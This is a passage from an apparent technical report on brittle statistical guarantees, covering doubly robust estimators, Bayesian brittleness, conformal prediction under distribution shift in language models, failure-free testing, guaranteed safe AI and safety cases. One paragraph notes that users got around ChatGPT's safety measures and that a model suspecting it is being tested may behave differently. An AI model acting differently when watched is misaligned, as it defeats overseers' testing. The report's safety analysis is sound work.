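E[(m̂ − m)(1 − π/π̂)].

This is zero if either model is correct (*Three Routes to One Answer*, 2026).

If both models are wrong, their errors multiply. For example, if a group of people respond 20% of the time and the regression overestimates their outcomes by 2, an estimated response probability of 40% gives a combined error of 1, which is smaller than the error from regression alone. An estimate of 10% gives an error of −2, and an estimate of 1% gives −38. Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025), in *Rescuing double robustness*, call this double fragility and argue that researchers should usually expect both models to be wrong. *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference* (2026) describes one way both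 can go wrong. Automatic selection may drop variables that each model needs, even if the original list was sufficient.

Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated what can happen when a doubly robust estimator's outcome and response models are both wrong. Their simulation loosely resembles a study of dieting and body mass among high-school students. The true mean is 210, half of the outcomes are missing, and the respondents' mean is 200. The analyst sees only distorted versions of the four variables that determine both the outcome and the chance of responding. The resulting models are wrong but look trustworthy. In one sample, the regression explained 81% of the variance and a plot of its residuals showed little sign of trouble. With 1,000 people per sample, the root mean squared error over 1,000 samples was 1.7 for plain regression and 157 for the standard doubly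 robust estimator. Kang and Schafer concluded that, in at least some settings, two wrong models are not better than one.

Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, replied that the simulation favoured regression, through luck or "cherry-picking", because its wrong line extrapolated well to the people who did not respond. They repeated the simulation, then swapped the observed and missing outcomes and kept everything else the same. The table gives the typical errors when both models are wrong and each sample has 1,000 people.

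| Method | Original data | Observed and missing outcomes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Weighting alone | 204 | 2.5 |
| Weighting alone, with weights rescaled to sum to one | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Standard doubly robust estimator | 84 | 3.4 |
| Doubly robust estimator using a weighted regression | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Regression was the best method on the original data and the worst after the swap, while simple weighting went from worst to best. The difference between the figure of 84 and Kang and Schafer's 157 shows how much these averages depend on a few samples. In one sample, the doubly robust estimate of the mean was −2,213 because of a single person, whose true probability of responding was about 1 in 39 but whose estimated probability was 1 in 17,068. Robins and colleagues had already warned about such variable weights, and Kang and Schafer also blame small estimated probabilities.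 But extreme samples explain only part of the error, since the median error in Kang and Schafer's simulation, which such samples barely affect, was 5.3 for the standard doubly robust estimator and 1.2 for regression.

Doubly robust estimators do better when nobody's estimated probability of responding is close to zero. In a clinical trial with dropout that Kang and Schafer mention, the smallest estimated probabilities were 0.07 and 0.14, and a doubly robust method slightly outperformed one based on a full model. Small errors in both models may also be harmless. In a simulation in *Cross-Fitted Doubly Robust Estimation with Student-t Outcome Engines* (2026), leaving out the nonlinear terms produced almost no bias in any estimator, although the paper calls this test too mild to show the benefit of double robustness.

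Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, place the dispute within a wider divide between a "likelihood-oriented" school and a "weighting-based" school. Robins and colleagues point out that the divide is less sharp than it looks, since plain regression is doubly robust. Least squares makes the respondents' residuals sum to zero when multiplied by any input. If the second model makes 1/π̂ a weighted sum of the inputs, the correction term is therefore zero and the doubly robust estimate equals the regression estimate. Few people would choose this second model, because it allows probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1, but the result shows again that the same estimator can be justified under different sets of assumptions.

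Several repairs limit the damage. Robins and colleagues prefer estimators that stay within the range of possible values, since the simple weighted estimate of a proportion can exceed 17 when one respondent in a sample of 1,000 has a weight above 17,000. They also suggest fitting many regression and response models and comparing the estimates from every combination. If a response model is correct, the estimates that use it should agree in large samples, whichever regression model is used. Testa and colleagues keep the doubly robust estimate between the regression and weighting estimates, with a small margin on either side. Its error cannot exceed that of the worse method by more than the margin, and it remains accurate in large samples if either model is correct. This protection is limited when the weighting estimate is far off.

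### Bayesian brittleness

Bayesian inference uses an especially full model. It needs the probability of the data under each parameter value and also a prior, the probability of each parameter value before anyone sees the data. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that tiny changes to such a model can reverse its conclusions.

They begin with a case where inference is robust because the number of possible outcomes is finite. A bag contains 102 coins, one of which always lands heads. Someone draws a coin, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. If the other coins are fair, the probability that this is the unusual coin is 91%. If the other coins land heads 49% of the time, the correct answer is 93%. Someone who assumes they are fair and miscounts the bag as 100 coins still gets 91%.

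When measurements are continuous, however, nearly identical models can give very different estimates. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) gives an example in which a single observation equals 1/2 and the original model estimates the mean as 1/2. A second model differs only in a very narrow gap around 1/2, where the density is zero for every parameter value below 0.999. If the measurement is precise enough to place the observation inside the gap, it rules out all those values, and the estimated mean jumps to nearly 1. A third model, with a different gap, would move the estimate to nearly 0. The three models give almost the same probability to every event, so even a large dataset drawn from one of them might not distinguish it from the others.

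The theorem concerns the worst model near the original, not a typical one. An obvious objection is that nobody would write down a model with a gap exactly where the observation later falls. The result also depends on how we measure nearness. If the densities had to agree to within 1% at every point, one observation could change the odds between two parameter values by only about 2%. But even then, 1,000 observations could, in the worst case, change the odds by a factor of nearly 500 million.

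Owhadi and colleagues see a conflict between learning and robustness. If the data were equally likely under every parameter value, a small change to the prior could not have a large effect, but we would learn nothing from the data. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) remarks that the brittleness does not appear to be mainly due to Bayesian methods and holds more generally. These results show that specifying everything does not protect against small errors, but they do not show that full models are worse than partial ones.

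A less contrived failure involves rare events. With enough data, a normal model matches the true mean and variance of almost any distribution, but it could still underestimate the chance of a value six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 14 million. Owhadi and colleagues call this comparison "almost perversely extreme", because even a moderate sample would show that the data were not normal. They worry more about distributions that look normal in the middle but have fatter tails that a sample of reasonable size may not reveal.

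### Manski's law of decreasing credibility

According to Charles Manski's law of decreasing credibility, a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. In the earlier survey example, the 60 percent figure depended on an assumption about nonresponse, while the range from 48 to 68 percent did not. If people who would have said no were less likely to respond, the 60 percent figure is wrong, but the range still contains the true percentage.

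The law favours assuming less, but it ranks assumptions by credibility only when one implies the other, so it does not determine whether covariate shift is more credible than label shift. It also does not cover how large the error will be when an assumption fails. The claim that either the regression or the response model is correct is weaker, and so more credible, than the claim that the regression is correct. In Kang and Schafer's simulation both claims were false, and the method based on the weaker claim had a much larger error.

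In the survey example, the conclusion weakens along with the assumptions. Many of the brittle methods in this section and earlier ones drop assumptions but still report a single number, so their remaining assumptions must be strong enough to determine that number. With Kang and Schafer's data, a researcher could instead drop both models and assume only that every outcome lies between 100 and 320, as nearly all of them do. Since the respondents average 200 and half of the outcomes are missing, the mean must then lie between 150 and 260. This range contains the true value of 210 and rules out an estimate of −2,213. But it is 110 units wide, while plain regression typically missed by less than 2. However, as Robins and colleagues point out, when the weights vary this much, a researcher generally cannot tell from the data whether regression is the method to trust.

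## Safety guarantees that rest on few assumptions

The range from 150 to 260 in the previous section is trustworthy because it needs only one weak assumption. Several methods for making AI systems safe are likewise meant to give firm guarantees under few assumptions. Conformal prediction and failure-free testing need the fewest, since neither requires a model of how the data arise, though both require new cases to resemble those already examined.

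### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single prediction with a range or a set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) credits the method to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators, who developed it in the early 2000s. The method works with any predictive model, including one that nobody understands.

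Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days each patient will stay, and it wants ranges with 95% coverage. It sets aside 99 past patients whose records played no part in training the model. These are the calibration cases. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, then has three steps:

1. Score each calibration case by the size of the model's error, in days.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target coverage and n is the number of calibration cases. Here 0.95 · 100 = 95, so the cutoff is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores.
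3. For a new patient, report every length of stay whose score would not exceed the cutoff. If the cutoff is 3 days and the model predicts 6, the range is 3 to 9 days.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a short proof that this works. Their only assumption about the data is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients (99 old and one new) is equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The range contains the true length of stay exactly when the new score is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99, which happens when its rank is 95 or lower. The probability of that is 95/100, and ties can only raise it.

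The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. A poor model makes large errors, so the cutoff is large and the ranges are wide, but they still contain the true length of stay 95% of the time. The method does need enough calibration cases. With 18, the cutoff would be the 19th smallest score, which does not exist, so the hospital would have to report a range that includes every possible length of stay.

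For a model that chooses among a few answers, an answer's score is usually one minus the probability the model assigns to it. The method then reports every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff.

### Why 95% coverage can hide a dangerous group

The 95% coverage is an average over all patients. Suppose 5% of patients have sepsis, and the model's ranges miss for all of them but are right for everyone else. Coverage is then exactly 95% overall but zero for those with sepsis. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) describes this as a trade in which ranges miss too often for some inputs and are needlessly wide for others.

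The hospital could calibrate on sepsis patients separately, which would guarantee 95% coverage for them too. It would need at least 19 past cases of sepsis and would have to know in advance that sepsis was the group to worry about. It cannot do this for every kind of patient, because once it describes patients in enough detail, no two are alike.

The 95% guarantee is also an average over the calibration cases the hospital might have drawn, so coverage for one particular cutoff can be higher or lower. With 99 independent calibration cases, about one hospital in 40 would get a cutoff whose true coverage is below 90%. A larger calibration set reduces this risk but doesn't improve coverage for the patients with sepsis.

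### How much coverage a shift can cost

Exchangeability fails if new patients differ systematically from past ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that if all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case from another, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. For example, if a tenth of new patients are of a kind the hospital has never treated, the distance is at most 0.1, so coverage of 95% would fall to no less than 85%.

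Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound that covers gradual change. They give calibration case i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and show that

lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the full data sequence and the same sequence after case i and the new case swap places. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weights do not lower the guaranteed coverage.

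Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 daily observations, and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 a day. With equal weights, the bound on lost coverage is 10 percentage points. If each observation gets 1% less weight than the one a day later, the bound falls to 2 points. However, the cutoff then depends mostly on the last few hundred days, which makes it less stable. Barber and colleagues compared the two approaches on records of Australian electricity use with a target of 90%. With equal weights, coverage fell far below the target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

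Conformal prediction is not very brittle by the definition used for other methods, because a small shift can cause only a small loss of coverage. But it is hard to know whether the shift is small. Two distributions can have a distance close to 1 because of a detail that does not matter, such as a new scanner that leaves a mark in the corner of every image. Barber and colleagues therefore also prove a version that compares only the scores, so changes that do not affect the model's errors do not count. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities of falling below each cutoff. But computing the new scores requires the true answers, so a hospital with only unlabeled new cases cannot calculate any of these bounds. It has to assume a limit on the shift, much as a researcher has to assume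 a limit on how far a moment condition is violated.

### Corrections that learn from past misses

If the truth becomes known soon after each prediction, the forecaster can adjust the ranges as they go. Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed α with a value that changes after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the range at time t missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. They use a target miss rate of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each miss then lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.0005.

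After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With their settings and α₁ = 0.1, this is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000. The result holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses, because αₜ can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it drops below 0, the method reports every possible value and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. The sum of the adjustments therefore stays bounded, and their average shrinks towards zero as T grows.

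Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate. With a fixed α, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis. With the changing α, coverage over any two-year period stayed within the variation that chance alone would produce. They showed results for four stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

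*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over time. A forecaster who reported every possible value nine days out of ten, and an empty range on the tenth, would satisfy it perfectly. The correction also comes only after misses. If conditions change so that αₜ has to fall from 0.1 to 0.01, the forecaster must first miss at least 20 times. This is acceptable for electricity demand but not for an accident that must not happen even once.

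### Tests on language models

Recent tests on language models show that ordinary changes in use can break the standard guarantee. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. For each of 16 models, they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, using all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. Every model had coverage well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several had coverage below the target on more than half of the pairs.

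They then gave more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new subject, using text embeddings to measure resemblance. This raised every model's median coverage and made the answer sets only modestly larger. The method requires a batch of unlabeled questions from the new subject, and it helps only to the extent that similar questions produce similar errors.

Coverage can also fail when the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the numerical precision of a model's weights, which operators often reduce to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its top answer. They calibrated eight small models under each of 12 combinations of these settings, then tested them all at low precision and low temperature. The table shows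 average coverage over the eight models, against a target of 90%.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

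Changing a model's temperature after setting a cutoff can exclude the right answer. For example, a model at a temperature of 1 might give the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong answer 0.8. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the right answer's probability drops to about 0.06 and its score rises from 0.8 to 0.94. A cutoff of 0.85 set at the higher temperature would include the right answer there but exclude it at the lower one.

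An operator can avoid this failure by calibrating under the settings the deployed model will use. If those settings are unknown, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every combination and keeping the largest cutoff. Their method restored the target in nearly all their tests, but it produced larger answer sets and assumes that the real settings are among those tried.

Conformal methods can also filter a model's text. The filter splits a response into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a cutoff, so that there is, say, a 90% chance that every remaining claim is true. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on models that answer from supplied reference texts. When the claims used to set the cutoff came from GPT-4 and the test claims came from a smaller model, the share of fully correct responses could fall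 below the target, most clearly on mathematics.

They also replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. As the share of false claims grew, accuracy fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought accuracy back to the target, but the filter then left many responses empty. An empty response counts as correct because it contains no false claims, so a filter can meet its target without being useful.

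Not every shift does harm. In a language task in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), standard conformal prediction roughly met its target even though the mix of topics had changed, but its results varied more than an adaptive method's. An operator cannot tell from the guarantee whether a shift will do harm.

### Testing without a failure

A simpler guarantee comes from running a system many times and seeing no failures. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of 3,000 trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. A system with a higher failure rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, so showing that a system fails at most once in a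 million uses takes about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation needs no model of how the system works, but it assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as real use. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios, each in 30 wordings, and the wording never affects the outcome. Then the testers effectively have 100 trials, and the bound is 3%.

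Suppose instead that 10% of real use is of a new kind that the tests left out, and the system fails on 5% of it. If the failure rate on familiar cases is at the bound of 0.1%, the overall rate is

0.9 · 0.1% + 0.1 · 5% = 0.59%,

about six times the supposed limit. Three million more trials on familiar cases would still leave a rate of 0.5%. If the testers had drawn their 3,000 cases from real use, about 300 would have been of the new kind, and the chance of seeing no failure among them would have been about two in ten million. Even 59 cases of the new kind would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

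*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. This record supports a low failure rate only while traffic stays the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. People may also search for failures on purpose. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than in real use, so test and real use may not be exchangeable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

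Engineers can reach low failure rates with fewer trials by combining components. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this reasoning and state that it requires independence. But if both detectors fail together once in 10,000 cases, perhaps in thick fog, the joint failure rate is about 100 times higher than calculated. Language models that judge each other's answers share mistakes much more often than this.

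### The chance that the assumption is false

All these guarantees are conditional. Let A stand for everything a guarantee assumes, and suppose someone has proved that if A holds, the probability of harm is at most δ. Then

P(harm) = P(harm | A) · P(A) + P(harm | not A) · P(not A) ≤ δ + P(not A).

If δ is one in a million and there is a 5% chance that A is false, the bound on the probability of harm is 5.0001%. A better proof that lowers δ to one in a billion would leave the bound at about 5%, while halving the chance that A is false would reduce it to about 2.5%. A developer who wants to claim a one-in-a-million bound has to be nearly that confident in A, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence for a new kind of system.

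Assuming less helps when it lowers the same sum. Suppose a developer can replace A with a weaker assumption that has only a 1% chance of being false, but this raises the best provable δ a thousandfold, to 0.1%. The bound still falls from 5% to 1.1%. But the number of assumptions matters less than how doubtful they are. If a proof has one assumption with a 5% chance of being false and nine with a 0.01% chance each, removing all nine makes the proof look far more general but lowers the bound only from 5.09% to 5%.

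The bound treats harm as certain whenever A is false, which may overstate the risk. If harm followed only 1% of the time, the total would be about 0.05%. This is why brittleness matters. Barber and colleagues' bound, for example, limits the damage from a small shift, so the guarantee keeps some value when exchangeability fails slightly. But the 1% figure would need its own justification, and it could be far too low if an attacker or an optimizing system searches for cases in which A fails.

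Another objection is that P(not A) is a matter of judgement, because there is rarely a record of how often similar assumptions have failed. The inequality holds for whatever probability a reader assigns, so someone who gives A a 1% chance of being false gets a bound of about 1%, and someone who gives it 20% gets a bound of about 20%. A correct proof does not settle their disagreement, but it limits it to how likely A is to be false, since they no longer need to discuss the ways a system could cause harm while A holds.

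### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in very capable systems, and that developers should have to supply quantitative guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

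The guaranteed safe AI proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The world model can describe a set of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the verifier then checks the system against all of them. Suppose a warehouse robot needs one second and one metre to stop. If people walk at no more than 2 metres per second, a robot that starts to brake whenever someone comes within 3 metres will never hit anyone while it is moving. The proof does not depend on where people want to go. But it does not cover a person running at 4 metres per second, who could reach the robot before it stops.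 Allowing for speeds of 10 metres per second would cover almost everybody, but the robot would have to keep 11 metres away from people and might never get any work done. Designers face the same trade-off when they choose the size of an ambiguity set in distributionally robust optimization.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly which threats to worry about. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* calls for extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson's example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee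 that the program would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model, not the world, but replies that the model only has to be sound, meaning that everything it specifies is true, even if it leaves a lot unspecified. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be reliable without giving the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy depends on beliefs that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that testing avoids assumptions, but it doesn't show that a particular world model's assumptions are likely to be true.

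They also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which is what would make them dangerous, then accurate world models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because a system needs only one workable plan to cause harm and can use whichever part of the world it understands best, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might try.

Guarantees also weaken over longer periods. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, so a policy proved safe for n steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps and 37% for 1,000. The critics complain that guarantees might hold only for short periods. The reply is that short guarantees are still useful, because operators can verify the system again before each new period and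 switch to a safe mode if they can't. That works if operators find out between periods whether the model was wrong. Otherwise, a hundred runs of 10 steps are no safer than one run of 1,000.

Even with a perfect world model, a safety guarantee depends on the specification being right. Designers often have to use a measurable stand-in for harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in may stop tracking harm when a capable system optimizes for it. For example, a rule that a robot must never touch a person would still allow it to park in front of a fire exit. The guarantee also assumes that the verifier and the hardware work as described, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

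These assumptions are easiest to defend when the system's environment is digital. One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is translating a program from C to Rust, with a proof that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain security flaws. The world model then consists of little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

The largest public programme based on these ideas has moved in this direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, had planned to support a general-purpose workflow for building such systems, but its *Safeguarded AI* page lists that part as cancelled. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership described a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance, including the verification of software and hardware. The programme now applies these tools to cybersecurity,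 a change ARIA attributes to the rapid advance of AI. The decision leaves the hardest part of the general approach, modelling people and institutions, largely untested, but it is not evidence that the approach fails.

### Incomplete models and infra-Bayesianism

A world model that leaves some things unspecified needs a theory of how to learn and make decisions with it. Ordinary Bayesian learning is a poor fit, because its hypotheses are fully specified models and its standard guarantees assume that one of them is true. This assumption is implausible when the environment contains people, other computers and the learner itself.

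Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed using incomplete models instead. An incomplete model, which is a partially specified model in this report's terms, is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of its members also belongs to the set. For example, the claim that every even-numbered day will be dry corresponds to the set of all distributions in which even days are dry, whatever happens on odd days. Kosoy showed that a forecaster can combine a list of such models so that, if the truth satisfies any one of them, the forecasts eventually come to satisfy it too. In the example, the forecaster can learn that even days are dry without having to learn what happens on odd days.

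Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, extends this from forecasts to decisions. As in distributionally robust optimization, the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case average reward over the set. If the agent has several incomplete models, it weights each model's worst case by that model's prior probability.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for a dry day without an umbrella, 0 for a wet day without one, and 0.7 for any day with one. An agent that believes only that even days are dry will carry an umbrella only on odd days. Its average reward will be 0.85, whatever the weather on odd days. An agent with a complete model might leave the umbrella at home on odd days because only 20% of past odd days were wet, so it expects 0.8 instead of 0.7 on those days. If that pattern continues, the second agent does slightly better, averaging 0.9. If every odd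 day then turns wet, its average falls to 0.5 until it starts carrying an umbrella on odd days.

When new evidence arrives, an agent that updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule may abandon a plan it correctly judged best at the start, because the worst case has changed. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by also tracking what the plan would have earned if events had gone differently.

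The theory assumes that at least one incomplete model is correct about what it specifies, rather than that one hypothesis is completely right. This assumption is much weaker, but it can still fail, as it would if an even day were wet. The agent's models must also rule out enough outcomes. If every model allows any action to end in disaster, all actions have the same worst case and the theory gives no reason to prefer one to another. Guarantees about learning usually also require early mistakes to be recoverable, since an agent cannot learn from an accident that destroys it. The reward also has to represent what people want, which is the specification problem again.

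Supporters of guaranteed safe AI see this work as a possible foundation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Kosoy among those who have built this kind of open-endedness into mathematical models, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions infra-Bayesian probabilities as one way to represent what a world model leaves open. The work's main results so far are theorems, and the worst case over a rich set of distributions can be very hard to compute.

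### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A proof, a failure-free test or a conformal guarantee can be one of the steps. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous systems to be required to produce a safety case. For frontier AI, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a template for a case that argues a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Such an argument depends on the assumptions that the testers brought out the model's full ability and that the test tasks were no harder than real attacks.

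A safety case is useful because its writers can state each assumption and explain how someone will monitor it. A hospital that uses a model to recommend treatments might include the following in its safety case.

| Assumption | How the hospital could monitor it | What the monitor would miss |
|---|---|---|
| New patients resemble those in the tests | Compare their recorded characteristics every week | A change in how symptoms relate to disease |
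| The model runs with the settings used in the tests | Log the settings of every run | A difference that the log does not record |
| Doctors catch most of the model's mistakes | Have specialists review a random sample of decisions | Mistakes that doctors and specialists share |

Monitoring improves the bound from before. Suppose that when A fails, a monitor notices with probability m and switches to a safe fallback before any harm occurs. The bound becomes roughly

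δ + (1 − m) · P(not A).

With a 5% chance that A is false and m = 90%, this is 0.5% instead of 5%. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that makes the fallback easier to trust. A capable controller runs the system, and the verifier checks only that a simpler, more cautious controller could still return the system to safety from wherever it will be a few steps later.

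The hospital now has to justify the 90%, which is feasible for frequent errors. If the true coverage of its 95% ranges has dropped to 85%, a random sample of 100 patients will contain at least 10 misses about 94% of the time, compared with 3% if coverage is still 95%. An alarm at 10 misses would therefore usually work. One-in-a-million disasters are too rare to monitor by counting, so the hospital would have to monitor the assumptions themselves. Some failures, such as a shared error that makes several classifiers agree on the wrong answer, don't show up in the available data, and for those m could be close to zero.

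Developers also cannot monitor an assumption that nobody has written down in the safety case. Before Doula and Mühlhäuser published their audit, a careful developer might have listed exchangeable patients as an assumption of conformal prediction without thinking of the temperature setting.
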